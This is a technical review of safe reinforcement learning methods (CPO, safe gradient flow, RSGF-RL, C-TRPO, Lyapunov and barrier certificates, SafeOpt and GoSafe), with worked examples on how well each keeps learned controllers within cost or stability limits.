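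The trust region keeps this error small but doesn't remove it. Even with exact estimates, the new cost can exceed the limit by up to

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)

where ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from choosing one action with the new policy instead of the old one. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this allowance is 14 times ε. Real violations are probably much smaller, since this is a worst-case bound, but it means that CPO is not guaranteed to stay in the safe set.

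Milosevic and colleagues say that in practice CPO tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it by a lot. One reason is that its cost estimates are noisy. Another is that the cost condition has no effect until the policy is near the limit, so the learner may approach it without slowing down. Once the policy exceeds the limit, CPO ignores the reward and takes steps only to reduce the cost.

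### The smallest safe correction to the gradient

A barrier condition makes the learner slow down as it approaches the limit. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, derive an update rule of this kind, called the *safe gradient flow*, for constrained optimisation in general. They treat gradient descent as the system to be controlled and look for the smallest correction that satisfies the barrier condition. With one constraint, the parameters move in the direction ξ that solves

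minimise ½‖ξ + ∇L(θ)‖² subject to ∇h(θ)ᵀξ ≥ −αh(θ)

The quantity to minimise is half the squared distance between ξ and the ordinary gradient direction, −∇L. The constraint is the familiar condition dh/dt ≥ −αh, since h changes at the rate ∇hᵀξ when θ moves in the direction ξ. This is a quadratic program with a linear constraint, which standard software solves quickly. With a single constraint no solver is necessary, because the solution has a closed form:

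ξ = −∇L + λ∇h, where λ = max(0, (∇hᵀ∇L − αh)/‖∇h‖²)

If the ordinary gradient direction already satisfies the barrier condition, λ is zero and the learner follows that direction unchanged. Otherwise, the correction moves θ in the direction that increases h fastest, by only as much as the condition requires, and does not change motion parallel to the boundary.

Suppose the loss in the scalar example pushes the gain k upward at a rate of 0.3, and α = 1. At k = 1.5, the barrier condition allows any rate up to 1.2, so there is no correction. At k = 2.0, it allows only 0.106, and the correction removes the remaining 0.194. At k = 2.1, it allows no upward motion.

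With several constraints, each has its own weight λ, and solving the program gives the weights. They play the same role as the adjustable weights in Lagrangian methods, but a Lagrangian method changes its weights gradually over many updates, while the safe gradient flow recomputes them at every point, before any violation has occurred.

The proof of invariance is the same as for a physical state, because at h = 0 the constraint doesn't allow h to fall, which is Nagumo's condition. This proof works only if every safe point has at least one direction that satisfies the constraints. Allibhoy and Cortés guarantee this by assuming that every boundary point has a direction leading strictly inward with respect to all the constraints that are at their limits there. For a single constraint, this means that the gradient of h is not zero on the boundary. They also show that if the gradients of the loss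 and the constraints change gradually enough with θ, then ξ does too, which makes the path unique.

As with physical states, the barrier condition pulls θ back toward the safe set if it starts slightly outside. Inside the set, the loss never rises, and θ stops changing only at points where, to first order, no small safe change would reduce the loss. Such a point can still be far from the best safe policy.

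Allibhoy and Cortés compared the safe gradient flow with five other continuous-time methods on a problem with two variables. A method that penalised violations left the permitted set and missed the optimum. A logarithmic barrier method stayed inside the set but also missed the optimum. The continuous form of a Lagrangian method reached the optimum but left the set on the way. The safe gradient flow reached the optimum without leaving the set. Another method did as well, but it projects onto the permitted set itself, which may fail when the set isn't convex. Safe parameter sets usually aren't convex, so this favours the safe gradient flow.

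All this assumes that h and its gradient are known exactly, which is reasonable for linear systems with a known model, where the designer can tell from a gain matrix whether the loop is stable. The 2026 method of Chen and colleagues, described earlier, uses the flow in this setting.

### Why finite steps can leave the safe set

The invariance proof covers continuous motion, but a computer takes discrete steps of some size η, from θ to θ + ηξ. With α = 1 and η = 1, the barrier condition is identical to CPO's linear test, so in the scalar example the gain again goes from 2.0 to 2.106, which is outside the set. With one parameter, a slightly shorter step is enough to prevent this, since any η up to 0.94 keeps this update inside the set.

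With two or more parameters, shortening the step may not keep the update inside the safe set. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (Wang and Fazlyab, 2025) illustrates this with a safe set that is a disc of radius 1 and a loss equal to the second coordinate. At the point (1, 0), on the edge of the disc, the gradient descent direction is (0, −1), which is tangent to the edge. It satisfies the barrier condition because h isn't falling at that instant. But the edge curves away, so a step of length t ends √(1 + t²) from the centre, which is outside the disc for every positive t.

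A large α lets the learner approach the edge quickly and use most of its margin in a few steps. In preliminary numerical experiments, Allibhoy and Cortés found that the largest workable step size shrinks towards zero as α grows. They left a precise step-size rule to later work.

The remedy is to demand more of longer steps, by adding a quadratic term to the barrier condition:

∇h(θ)ᵀξ ≥ −αh(θ) + (β/2)‖ξ‖²

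At the edge of the disc, the learner must now move slightly inward. With β = 2 the direction becomes (−0.29, −0.71), and a full step ends at (0.71, −0.71), exactly on the circle. In the scalar example with α = 1 and β = 2, the condition at k = 2.0 is

1.6ξ + ξ² ≤ 0.17

The largest solution is ξ = 0.1, so a full step takes the gain to 2.1, exactly the boundary of the safe set.

These steps fit exactly because β = 2 matches the curvature of h in both examples. In general, let L be the largest rate at which the gradient of h can change with θ. Then h falls below its straight-line estimate by at most (L/2)η²‖ξ‖², and substituting the new condition gives

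h(θ + ηξ) ≥ (1 − αη)h(θ) + (η/2)(β − Lη)‖ξ‖²

If η is at most 1/α and β/L, the last term isn't negative, and every update keeps at least a fraction 1 − αη of the margin. This proves the discrete barrier condition from the start of the report for actual updates of θ. A larger β allows longer steps relative to ξ but also makes ξ shorter, so increasing β can't speed up learning without limit.

L is rarely known, and for a neural network, any bound that holds everywhere is likely to be so large that the steps become tiny. Wang and Fazlyab avoid this problem with a line search. Their algorithm computes ξ from the quadratic condition, tries a full step, and shortens it until the loss has fallen enough and all the constraints hold at the new point. The quadratic term guarantees that the search finds an acceptable step no smaller than a fixed positive size. Without this term, the steps could shrink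 until progress stopped, as they would at the edge of the disc.

In numerical tests on multi-agent motion planning, every iterate satisfied the constraints, and the solutions were about as good as those of methods that use second derivatives. But the line search needs a reliable way to check the constraints at each candidate point. In motion planning, the constraints are formulas, so they can be checked by calculation. Checking a candidate policy may require running it, in which case a failed check is itself an unsafe run. Other methods that need only pointwise safety evaluations have the same problem.

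### Estimating the constraint from trials

Mestres and colleagues apply the quadratic condition to reinforcement learning with unknown costs. They call the continuous version Robust Safe Gradient Flow and the learning algorithm RSGF-RL. Each cost V_j has a limit of zero, so h = −V_j and the condition becomes

αV_j(θ) + ∇V_j(θ)ᵀξ + (β/2)‖ξ‖² ≤ 0

for every cost j. One more constraint keeps the length of θ below a fixed bound. At each iteration, the algorithm runs the current policy for a number of episodes, estimates the costs and their gradients, and solves for ξ as if the estimates were exact.

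The margin left over in the inequality has to absorb the errors. If V̂_j is the estimated cost, the next policy meets the limit as long as the errors in the cost and in its gradient are both at most

M = [−(1 − αη)V̂_j + (η/2)(β − L_jη)‖ξ‖²] / (1 + η‖ξ‖)

For the full step from k = 2.0 to 2.1 in the scalar example, M is zero, so any error could make the update unsafe. A half step, to k = 2.05, stays safe with errors of up to 0.083. M can still be positive when the current policy is slightly over the limit, in which case the same bound guarantees that the next update brings the policy back within the limit.

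The number of episodes needed follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random quantities is likely to be from its true value. If all N episodes come from the current policy, the cost estimate is good enough when

N ≥ (2φ²/M²) ln(2/p)

where φ is the largest possible total cost of an episode. There is a similar condition for the gradient, which also grows with the number of parameters. When both hold, the next policy meets the limit with a probability of at least 1 − 2p.

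In one of the paper's experiments, an episode has about 50 steps, the discount factor is 0.98 and the cost of a step is at most about 1, so φ is roughly 32. If M is 0.1, a 95% guarantee for a single update takes about 900,000 episodes, even before considering the gradient. Extending the 95% guarantee to all 1,500 updates in the experiment only raises this to about 2.4 million episodes per update. The small margin is the main reason so many episodes are needed, since halving M quadruples the number. The experiment collected 100 new episodes per update, or 150,000 in all, so its safety record is an empirical result that the theorem almost certainly doesn't explain.

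### Reusing old episodes

RSGF-RL can also learn from episodes generated by earlier policies, which is what *off-policy* means. It multiplies the cost of an old episode by a weight:

∏ₜ π_θ(aₜ|sₜ) / ζ(aₜ|sₜ)

Each episode's weight is the probability of its actions under the current policy π_θ, divided by their probability under the policy ζ that produced them. The weights make the estimate correct on average. But they can become very large in long episodes, and then a few episodes dominate the estimate.

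To bound the weights, Mestres and colleagues assume that every policy chooses every action with a probability (or probability density) of at least ν in every state. A weight can then be as large as 1/ν raised to the number of steps, which is 10⁵¹ for ν = 0.1 and 51 steps. With a bound this large, adding old episodes makes the guarantee much harder to obtain. A tighter bound depends on how far apart the two policies' parameters are, so the theory supports reusing data only from policies very similar to the current one.

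A policy that satisfies this assumption also always has some chance of choosing the worst available action, so it can never rule out a dangerous action completely.

The algorithm converges with probability 1 to a point where no small safe change would improve the reward to first order, provided that its estimates keep improving, its steps shrink and some regularity conditions hold. The estimates can keep improving only if the amount of data per iteration keeps growing.

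### Tests in simulation

Mestres and colleagues tested the algorithm on two simulated tasks, with five runs for each method. In the first, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 floor plan to reach a target without entering obstacles. Its policy adds up 400 bell-shaped functions with two adjustable weights each, for a total of 800 parameters. In the second, a cart has to balance a pole without hitting a wall. Its policy uses 1,000 such functions, and training runs for 300 iterations of 30 episodes each.

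| | Navigation | Cart-pole |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 50 | 200 |
| Iterations | 1,500 | 300 |
| New episodes per iteration | 100 | 30 |
| α | 9 | 0.1 |
| β | 1 | 1 |
| Step size η | 0.1 | At most 0.001 |

In both tasks, RSGF-RL earned more reward than CPO, with or without old data. In the navigation task, its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training, or returned below it after an unsafe start. In the cart-pole task, every method stayed below the limit, including CPO, so RSGF-RL's only advantage there was in reward.

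The best version reused data and clipped the weights to between 0.8 and 1.2. Without clipping, the version that reused data did about as well as the one that used only new data. Clipping reduces the noise but makes the estimates wrong on average. The safety theorem assumes that they are right on average, so this is another reason it doesn't cover the best version.

The cart-pole settings were also very conservative. With α = 0.1, steps of at most 0.001 and two updates per iteration, the barrier condition would let training use up only about 6% of the initial margin if the estimates were exact. The navigation settings were much less conservative, since a single update could use up 90% of the initial margin.

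The cost limit was fairly loose. In the cart-pole task, a step beyond the wall has a cost of 0.9, but each safe step earns a credit of about 0.04 when the cart is near the centre. These credits add up to about 5 over an episode, so a policy could average about five discounted steps beyond the wall per episode and still count as safe. For the navigation task, the same calculation gives at most about 0.3 steps inside an obstacle. A designer who wanted the robot to avoid collisions in nearly every run would need a much tighter limit, which would leave less margin for estimation errors.

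### A trust region that ends at the limit

Milosevic and colleagues build the barrier into the trust region. Their algorithm, Constrained Trust Region Policy Optimization (C-TRPO), replaces CPO's two conditions with a single one:

D_KL + βD_φ ≤ δ

D_KL is the usual divergence between the current policy and the new one. D_φ compares the safety margins of the two policies and grows without bound as the new policy approaches the cost limit. In the ideal version, every trust region therefore contains only safe policies, however large δ is. The weight β sets how cautious the method is, and the update approaches CPO's as β goes to zero.

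When the steps become very small, the method turns into a flow in which the barrier slows down any motion towards the limit. The scalar example gives an idea of the effect. Suppose that β = 1 and that D_φ uses the function φ(x) = x ln x, as in the paper's experiments. The loss again pushes the gain upward at a rate of 0.3, which the flow divides by 1 + (slope of h)²/h:

| Gain k | Margin h | Rate under the C-TRPO flow | Rate under the safe gradient flow (α = 1) |
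|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.17 | 0.019 | 0.106 |
| 2.09 | 0.018 | 0.0017 | 0.010 |

The C-TRPO flow slows the gain's change even at 1.5, where the safe gradient flow does not yet affect it. With more parameters, the C-TRPO flow bends the path to run more nearly parallel to the boundary.

The invariance theorem mentioned at the start of the report applies to this flow. A second theorem shows that the reward converges to that of the best safe policy, whereas the safe gradient flow may stop at a local optimum. The reward converges even though the safe parameter set isn't convex, because the proof describes a policy by how often it visits each state and takes each action there, which makes the safe set convex and both reward and cost linear. However, the proof requires finitely many states and actions, and a parametrisation flexible enough to represent every policy.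 A table with separate numbers for every state satisfies this, but a neural network that controls a robot generally doesn't.

The practical algorithm loses part of this protection because it has to estimate a new policy's cost from the current policy's data, much as CPO does. The worst-case violation has the same form as CPO's, with δ replaced by the smaller δ − βD_φ.

The estimate of D_φ also swaps the roles of the two policies. With φ(x) = x ln x, the swapped version no longer grows without bound near the limit. It never exceeds the current policy's margin until the new policy's estimated cost reaches the limit, when the algorithm sets it to infinity. If β = 1 and the current margin is smaller than δ, the trust region can therefore extend up to the limit, where a small error in the cost estimate is enough to make the new policy unsafe. A logarithmic barrier, φ(x) = −ln x, would still grow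 without bound after the swap, but Milosevic and colleagues chose x ln x because it performed better in their experiments.

C-TRPO's recovery step, like CPO's, reduces the cost without optimizing reward. The algorithm resumes optimizing reward only once the cost is below 80% of the limit, which keeps the policy from hovering at the boundary.

Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other algorithms on eight simulated robot tasks, training each for 10 million steps with five random seeds. Four tasks reward distance travelled and penalise high speed. The other four reward reaching goals and penalise entering certain areas. Besides the final reward and cost, they measured *cost regret*, the sum of all violations of the cost limit during training.

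Averaged over the tasks, C-TRPO's reward was competitive with the best algorithms, and its final policies met the cost limit, unlike CPO's. Its cost regret was clearly lower than that of the other high-reward algorithms. One of these, a Lagrangian method, also ended within the limit but had crossed it more during training. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower cost regret than C-TRPO but earned less reward because it stayed so far below the limit.

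The regret was still above zero, so C-TRPO's policies left the safe set at times during training. The rule of waiting for 80% of the limit explains part of the improvement over CPO, since adding it to CPO also reduced violations. But C-TRPO without this rule had lower regret than CPO with it, so the new trust region seems to help too. Milosevic and colleagues also added noise to the cost estimates on one task. Violations grew with the noise while the final reward fell only slightly, so a designer who watched only the reward could have missed the problem.

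## How does a safety function over physical states limit policy changes?

The barrier function h(θ) in the last section measures a policy's expected cost, which the learner must estimate by running the policy. An older and more indirect approach defines the safety function over physical states and accepts a new policy only if that function still certifies it as safe.

In the scalar example, take v(x) = x² and require the state to shrink by at least a tenth at each step, so that v falls to at most 0.81 of its previous value. A gain k multiplies v by (1.2 − k)², so v certifies exactly the gains from 0.3 to 2.1. The learner thus gets the safe parameter set from a function of the physical state, without searching the parameter space.

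The check requires a model of the dynamics, and a more precise model lets the learner accept more policies. Suppose the learner does not know the number 1.2 exactly, only that it lies between 0.7 and 1.7. It can then accept only gains from 0.8 to 1.6, because only these work for every number in that range. If new data narrow the range to between 1.1 and 1.3, the acceptable gains run from 0.4 to 2.0.

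### A verified region that grows with the data

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) presents a learning algorithm based on this idea. The algorithm starts with a rough model, a Lyapunov function v and a policy that stabilises the system in a small region around the goal. A *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, learns the rough model's errors. For any state and action, it gives a predicted next state μ and an uncertainty σ, which is small near past measurements and large far from them.

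The theory assumes that, with high probability, the true next state is always within βσ of μ, for some known β. If v changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, then its value at the next state is at most

u = v(μ) + L_v βσ

The learner now lays a grid over the states, with no state further than τ from a grid point. At every grid point where v(x) ≤ c, it checks that

u < v(x) − Lτ

The margin Lτ covers the states between the grid points. L depends on how sharply v, the dynamics and the policy can change, so a policy that reacts abruptly needs a finer grid. If every grid point passes the check, the region where v ≤ c is forward invariant, and every path that starts there converges to the goal.

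Ideally, the policy update would find the policy that passes this check with the largest c, but that problem is intractable. The practical algorithm instead improves the policy by gradient descent, with a penalty for violating the inequality. It then holds the policy fixed and searches for the largest c that passes. If the region has shrunk, the learner can go back to the previous policy.

To expand the region, the learner tries the action with the most uncertain outcome among those sure to keep the next state inside it. The measurement reduces σ, which lets more grid points pass. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that an idealised version eventually certifies at least as large a region as a learner that knew the next value of v to within a chosen accuracy.

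The test of the practical version used a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover from large angles. The rough model had too low a mass and no friction, and the policy was a network with a little over 1,000 weights. After 50 measurements, the verified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one, and the pendulum never fell. But the β that the theory prescribes made learning slow, so the experiment used β = 2. With this value, the confidence bound holds for each state separately, not for all of them at once, so the run lacks the theorem's full guarantee.

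The main attraction of the approach is that the size of the grid depends on the number of state dimensions, which is usually far smaller than the number of policy weights. The number of weights matters only through the policy's steepness. The main limit is that the grid grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the pendulum's two dimensions need 10,000 checks, and a system with six would need a trillion. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2019) plans trajectories within confidence bounds and requires each to end in a safe set, but its tests also cover only small systems, a pendulum and a cart-pole.

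### A cost budget for every state

Berkenkamp and colleagues' theory needs somebody to supply v. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, construct the function from the current policy instead. As in the last section, b is the limit on the expected cost. Their function L(x) is the cost that the current policy can expect from state x onwards, plus a small allowance ε for every remaining step. The next policy has to satisfy

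c(x) + E[L(x⁺)] ≤ L(x)

at every state, where c(x) is the immediate cost and E[L(x⁺)] the expected value of L at the next state. Adding up these inequalities along a run shows that the new policy's expected cost is at most L at the starting state, and ε is chosen to make this equal to b. The condition is linear in the probabilities of the actions, so for a small problem a linear program at each state finds the best permitted policy. If the first policy is within the limit, every later one is too.

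In the version for large problems, ε is the unused budget divided by the expected number of steps. Suppose the limit is 5, the current policy has an expected cost of 3, and a run lasts about 100 steps. The next policy may then add up to 0.02 to the expected cost at each state. Suppose also that a better route crosses two obstacles at a single point, which adds 2 to the cost. The total of 5 is within the limit, but the learner cannot switch to this route in one update because 2 exceeds 0.02. It can take the route only 1% of the time at first and then increase this share gradually. If runs stay about equally long, the share reaches 63% after 100 updates and 95% after 300. Chow and colleagues prove that the permitted set contains the best policy if the current policy is close enough to it, but checking this requires an estimate of that distance.

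The test used a grid of 625 cells, in which a robot had to reach a destination while entering obstacles at most five times on average. When the dynamics were known, the policy-iteration version always returned a safe policy that performed well. When neural networks had to learn from trials, training began with a randomised policy, and once it found a safe policy, later policies stayed safe.

*Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to robots, which have infinitely many states and therefore infinitely many constraints. One version projects the parameters. It replaces each constraint with a linear estimate in θ and averages these over sampled states, which gives the same constraint as Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), so it no longer protects each state separately. The other version keeps a constraint for each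 state by building an action filter into the policy. The filter is a final network layer that moves every action to the nearest one satisfying a linearised constraint. This version often learned faster and broke the limit less than the parameter projection.

In a simulated navigation task, every algorithm tested ended above the limit on collision energy, which the paper attributes to approximation errors, randomness and a very strict limit. A policy with the final layer also drove a real robot 500 metres through an office and avoided the people in it. The policy had learned in simulation, so this gives little evidence about safety during training.

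### How much of the safety came from recovery

Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021), in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*, replaced the projection with a penalty:

−β log(ε − [Q(x, π(x)) − Q(x, π_B(x))])

Q(x, a) is the expected cost of taking action a and then following the current policy π_B. The penalty goes to infinity as the extra cost of the new policy π approaches the allowance ε. But the algorithm takes the penalty's gradient at the current policy, where the extra cost is zero, and then moves in a fixed direction as far as a trust region allows. The gradient there is the cost gradient multiplied by β/ε. The penalty therefore acts as a weight on the cost that rises as the allowance shrinks, and it cannot stop a step from exceeding the allowance. With the paper's usual β of 0.005, a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25, the weight is 0.1 at an expected cost of 20 and 5 at a cost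 of 24.9.

They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with three robots, for 20 million time steps each. They also added a baseline called BACKTRACK, which puts no safety constraint on its updates. It maximises reward while the latest policy is safe and minimises cost while it is unsafe, so it has only the recovery step that CPO and Chow and colleagues' method also use. None of the safe methods learned the four tasks with a four-legged robot, so the averages below cover the other eight:

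| Method | Unsafe policies during training | Final reward, relative to training without constraints |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 100% | 100% |
| Lagrangian | 53% | 47% |
| CPO | 55% | 21% |
| Chow and colleagues, action projection (reimplemented) | 49% | 30% |
| BACKTRACK | 68% | 45% |
| Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization | 6% | 38% |

Sikchi and colleagues conclude that recovery is enough to explain the safety of the two earlier methods. This is a little too strong, since both produced fewer unsafe policies than BACKTRACK. But about half of the earlier methods' policies were unsafe, even though in theory each update should have kept them within the limit or close to it. Most of the new method's violations came from one task, where 34% of its policies were unsafe and even training on the cost alone found no safe policy.

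### Learning the certificate along with the policy

A policy with a low expected cost can still crash occasionally. Luo and Ma (2021), in *Learning Barrier Certificates*, aimed for no violations during training. Their algorithm, CRABS, starts from a safe but useless policy and learns a barrier function h over the states. This function must be non-negative at the starting state and negative at every unsafe state. From any state where h is non-negative, it must also be non-negative at every next state possible under the model.

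The form of h takes care of the first two:

h(x) = 1 − softplus(f(x) − f(x₀)) − B(x)

Here f is a neural network, x₀ is the starting state, and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), which is always positive. The designer supplies B, which is close to zero at typical safe states and above 1 at unsafe ones. So h is about 0.31 at the start and negative at every unsafe state, whatever the weights of f are.

Training has to meet the third requirement. The algorithm searches for states where h is non-negative but might become negative at the next step, and adjusts f to remove them. It then trains the policy to earn more reward while h still certifies it, and collects more data inside the certified region, using the certified policy as a fallback. This search avoids Berkenkamp and colleagues' grid, but it can miss a bad state, so finding none does not prove that none exist.

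In four pendulum and cart-pole tasks with two to four state dimensions, CRABS had no violations in any of its four runs per task. The other algorithms had many, up to several hundred, and needed at least 80 unsafe runs even on the simplest pendulum task. The result is more impressive because three of the tasks reward the agent for going close to the safety boundary. The certificate assumes that the model's predicted range always contains the true next state. Luo and Ma say that guaranteeing this is an open problem. They approximate the range with the predictions of several separately trained networks, so the absence of violations is an experimental result, not a guaranteed one.

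### Why safe actions do not give a simple set of parameters

All these methods have to turn a condition on actions into a change in the policy's parameters. Cao and Borrelli's interleaved projected gradient descent addresses this step directly. In their setting, each state's safe actions form a convex set, but the safe parameters generally do not.

Suppose the policy in the scalar example is instead a network with two weights, u = −w₁w₂x, so that the gain is w₁w₂. The safe actions at every x still form an interval. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give a safe gain of 1, but their midpoint, (0, 0), gives a gain of zero, and the state then grows by a fifth at each step. The safe weights form two separate pieces, so projecting onto them may not give a unique result.

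Shared weights cause a second difficulty. With u = −kx, lowering the action by 0.1 at x = 1 means raising k by 0.1, which also lowers the action by 0.2 at x = 2, whether or not that helps. For a general network and N training states, one gradient step of size β towards the safe actions changes the action at state i by about

−(β/N) Σⱼ GᵢGⱼᵀrⱼ

where rⱼ is the excess to be removed at state j, and Gᵢ measures how the action at state i responds to each weight. Every state's correction thus affects every other state, unless GᵢGⱼᵀ happens to be zero. *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) avoids the problem of shape by restricting the controller so that the action depends on its parameters in an affine way, as a constant plus a weighted sum. The permitted parameters then form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides.

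Cao and Borrelli keep the general network and approximate the projection. After each ordinary imitation step, their method takes a block of safety steps, which adjust the weights to bring the network's actions closer to the nearest safe ones. The number of safety steps grows with the logarithm of the training time. If the method recomputes the nearest safe actions before every safety step, its guarantee depends on κ_S, the size of the unwanted part of each step relative to the wanted part. As long as κ_S stays below some number less than 1, the distance to the safe actions on the training states shrinks by at least a fixed factor per safety step and eventually goes to zero. If κ_S and the corresponding ratio for the imitation steps add up to less than 1, the guarantee also bounds how far the policy ends up from the best safe imitation.

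This guarantees that the policy approaches the safe set, which is weaker than forward invariance. In the racing test described earlier, nearly every evaluation run broke the constraints before epoch 90 of 300, so this kind of training belongs in a simulator. The trained networks then raced without a filter:

| Training method | Runs with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 55 of 360 | 5.144 s |
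| Penalty for unsafe actions, at its best weight | 21 of 360 | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved, safe actions computed once per block | 44 of 720 | 5.142 s |
| Interleaved, safe actions recomputed at every step | 7 of 720 | 5.139 s |

The coupling between states was strong. Only 6 to 7.5% of the states in the safety steps needed a correction, but 88 to 95% of the squared change in actions fell on states that needed none. This puts κ_S at about 0.94 or more, too high for the bound on imitation quality. Even at 0.94, the theory guarantees only that a block of eight safety steps, the longest used, removes about 39% of the distance to the safe actions.

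The improvement seems to have come mostly from the data. The learner gathered its training states by driving, and the safety steps changed where it drove. When Cao and Borrelli trained new networks by plain imitation on data from an interleaved run, 13 of 360 runs had a violation, compared with 110 of 360 for data from a plain run. The theory worked better in a simpler problem with two state dimensions, where about 70% of the states needed a correction. The interleaved method reduced violations there to 0–1% of runs.

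### The price of certifying every policy

A safety function over physical states is only as reliable as the model used to check it. If the true number in the scalar example is 1.5 but the learner's model bounds it between 1.1 and 1.3, the learner will accept a gain of 0.4, and the state will grow by a tenth at every step. *A Feasible Lyapunov Actor Penalty for Soft Actor Critic* (2026) notes that a Lyapunov condition on a model's predictions does not imply that the function falls on the real system. It therefore freezes the trained policy and tests it in 19 new runs. For a deterministic system, there is at least a 95% probability that the next run will be no worse than the worst of these. Testing each of 1,000 updates this way would take 19,000 runs, and the learner would discover unsafe policies by running them.

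Much of the work since the methods of 2017 to 2021 has tried to make the certificates more rigorous or reduce the computation they need. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) first identifies the dynamics, then trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together and formally verifies both. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) guarantees its conditions at every state, but its bound-based training only goes up to five dimensions. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) works in more than five dimensions and builds the verification into the training loss, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also scales well, but only for monotone systems, in which a higher starting state never leads to a lower later one.

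These four papers aim to certify one finished system or controller, but a learner needs a new certificate each time its policy changes. Other recent work addresses safety during learning. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) alternates between enlarging the safe region and improving the model, and had no constraint violations on classic control tasks. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from cautious policies and penalises uncertainty in the model, and it satisfied its constraint while learning on real hardware.

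A fixed safety function can also reject good policies. The matrices K and K′ from the start of the report each bring the state to zero in two steps, but switching between them can make the state grow without bound. No single Lyapunov function can certify both, so a learner that keeps a function certifying K will always reject K′. Rejecting K′ is right if the policy may change while the system is running, because any mixture of policies certified by the same function is safe. It is unnecessary if updates happen only between runs. Refitting the function to each new policy, as Luo and Ma do, avoids this problem, but changing the policy during a run is then safe only if the system is already inside the new policy's certified region.

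## What can be guaranteed when safety is known only from trials?

Certifying a policy with a function over physical states requires a model of the dynamics, which a learner may not have. Often the learner can only run a policy with parameters θ and record a safety margin h(θ), such as the smallest distance between a robot and an obstacle during the run. Each run gives the margin only for the θ tried, without a formula or gradient for h. To draw conclusions about another θ, the learner needs either a limit on how fast h can change with θ or a statistical test.

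### Growing a safe set from one safe policy

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which assumes that h changes by at most L per unit of distance in parameter space. A trial at θ′ then certifies every θ within a distance of h(θ′)/L. The learner can try one of these next, and that trial may certify more parameters.

In the scalar example, the slope of h(k) = 0.81 − (1.2 − k)² never exceeds 2.4 for gains between 0 and 2.4, so L = 2.4 is valid. A trial at k = 1 finds a margin of 0.77 and certifies the gains from 0.68 to 1.32. A trial at 0.68 extends the set down to 0.46, and a trial there extends it to 0.35. Further trials move the lower end closer to the true limit of 0.3 but never past it. If the designer had guessed L = 1, the first trial would have certified gains down to 0.23, which is unsafe.

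Real measurements are noisy, so suppose that the learner can determine h only to within ε. Sui and colleagues define a *reachability operator*, which adds to a safe set S everything that trials inside S can certify:

R_ε(S) = S ∪ {θ : h(θ′) − ε − L‖θ − θ′‖ ≥ 0 for some θ′ in S}

Applying the operator repeatedly to the initial safe set gives the largest set that a learner with this accuracy can ever certify. In the example with ε = 0.1, this set contains the gains from 0.36 to 2.04. A small reachable set is better in ordinary reachability analysis, but here a large one is better because the learner may only try policies inside it.

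SafeOpt estimates h with a Gaussian process, which gives a confidence interval for every candidate θ, and uses the lower end to certify candidates as safe. It then considers the certified candidates that might be the best policy or might help to enlarge the safe set, and tries the one with the widest interval. Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial is safe and the learner gets within ε of the best reachable policy. The proof assumes that L and a bound on the complexity of h are known. It also requires intervals that, for δ = 0.05, extend more than 200 standard deviations in each direction by the tenth trial, unless the trials carry very little information.

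Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used SafeOpt to tune a quadrotor's controller. The algorithm suits controllers with few parameters, because it keeps an interval for every candidate, and the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Choosing the Lipschitz constant L is also a problem, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) points out that one way of avoiding that choice gives up the guarantees on exploration.

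### Safe regions that lie apart

If L is correct, every point within h(θ′)/L of θ′ is safe, including those on the straight line from θ′ to a newly certified θ. The learner therefore stays in the connected piece of the safe parameter set where it started, however many trials it makes. The safe weights of the earlier two-weight network, u = −w₁w₂x, form two such pieces, so SafeOpt can't get from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). This does no harm here because both pieces contain the same gains, but in general the best policy may be in a piece the learner can't reach.

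*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) gets around this by monitoring the physical state during each trial. A robot takes time to fall, and another controller may be able to catch it. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt as usual, then learns which physical states its certified policies can safely start from. It then tries policies from anywhere in the parameter space. If the state reaches the edge of the region where a certified policy can take over, the algorithm switches to that policy and ends the trial. A policy that completes its trial without a switch joins the safe set, and SafeOpt explores around it.

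The safety guarantee is the same as SafeOpt's. Finding the best policy overall further requires that policy's path to stay inside the largest region of states the learner can certify. If a good policy's path briefly left that region, the algorithm would interrupt it every time. The theory also assumes continuous monitoring and a path that depends only on the policy and the starting state. With random disturbances, a single completed trial would not prove that a policy is safe.

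The test used a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to a rotating arm, with two gains to tune. The global search began after 20 trials of ordinary SafeOpt and 100 trials to learn the region of safe states. It had to interrupt most of its trials, but it found a second safe region with a slightly better controller, and the pole never fell. An algorithm that tolerates failures found a similar controller in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Baumann and colleagues used confidence intervals of a fixed width, about 1.7 standard deviations each way, so the theorem doesn't explain why the pole never fell.

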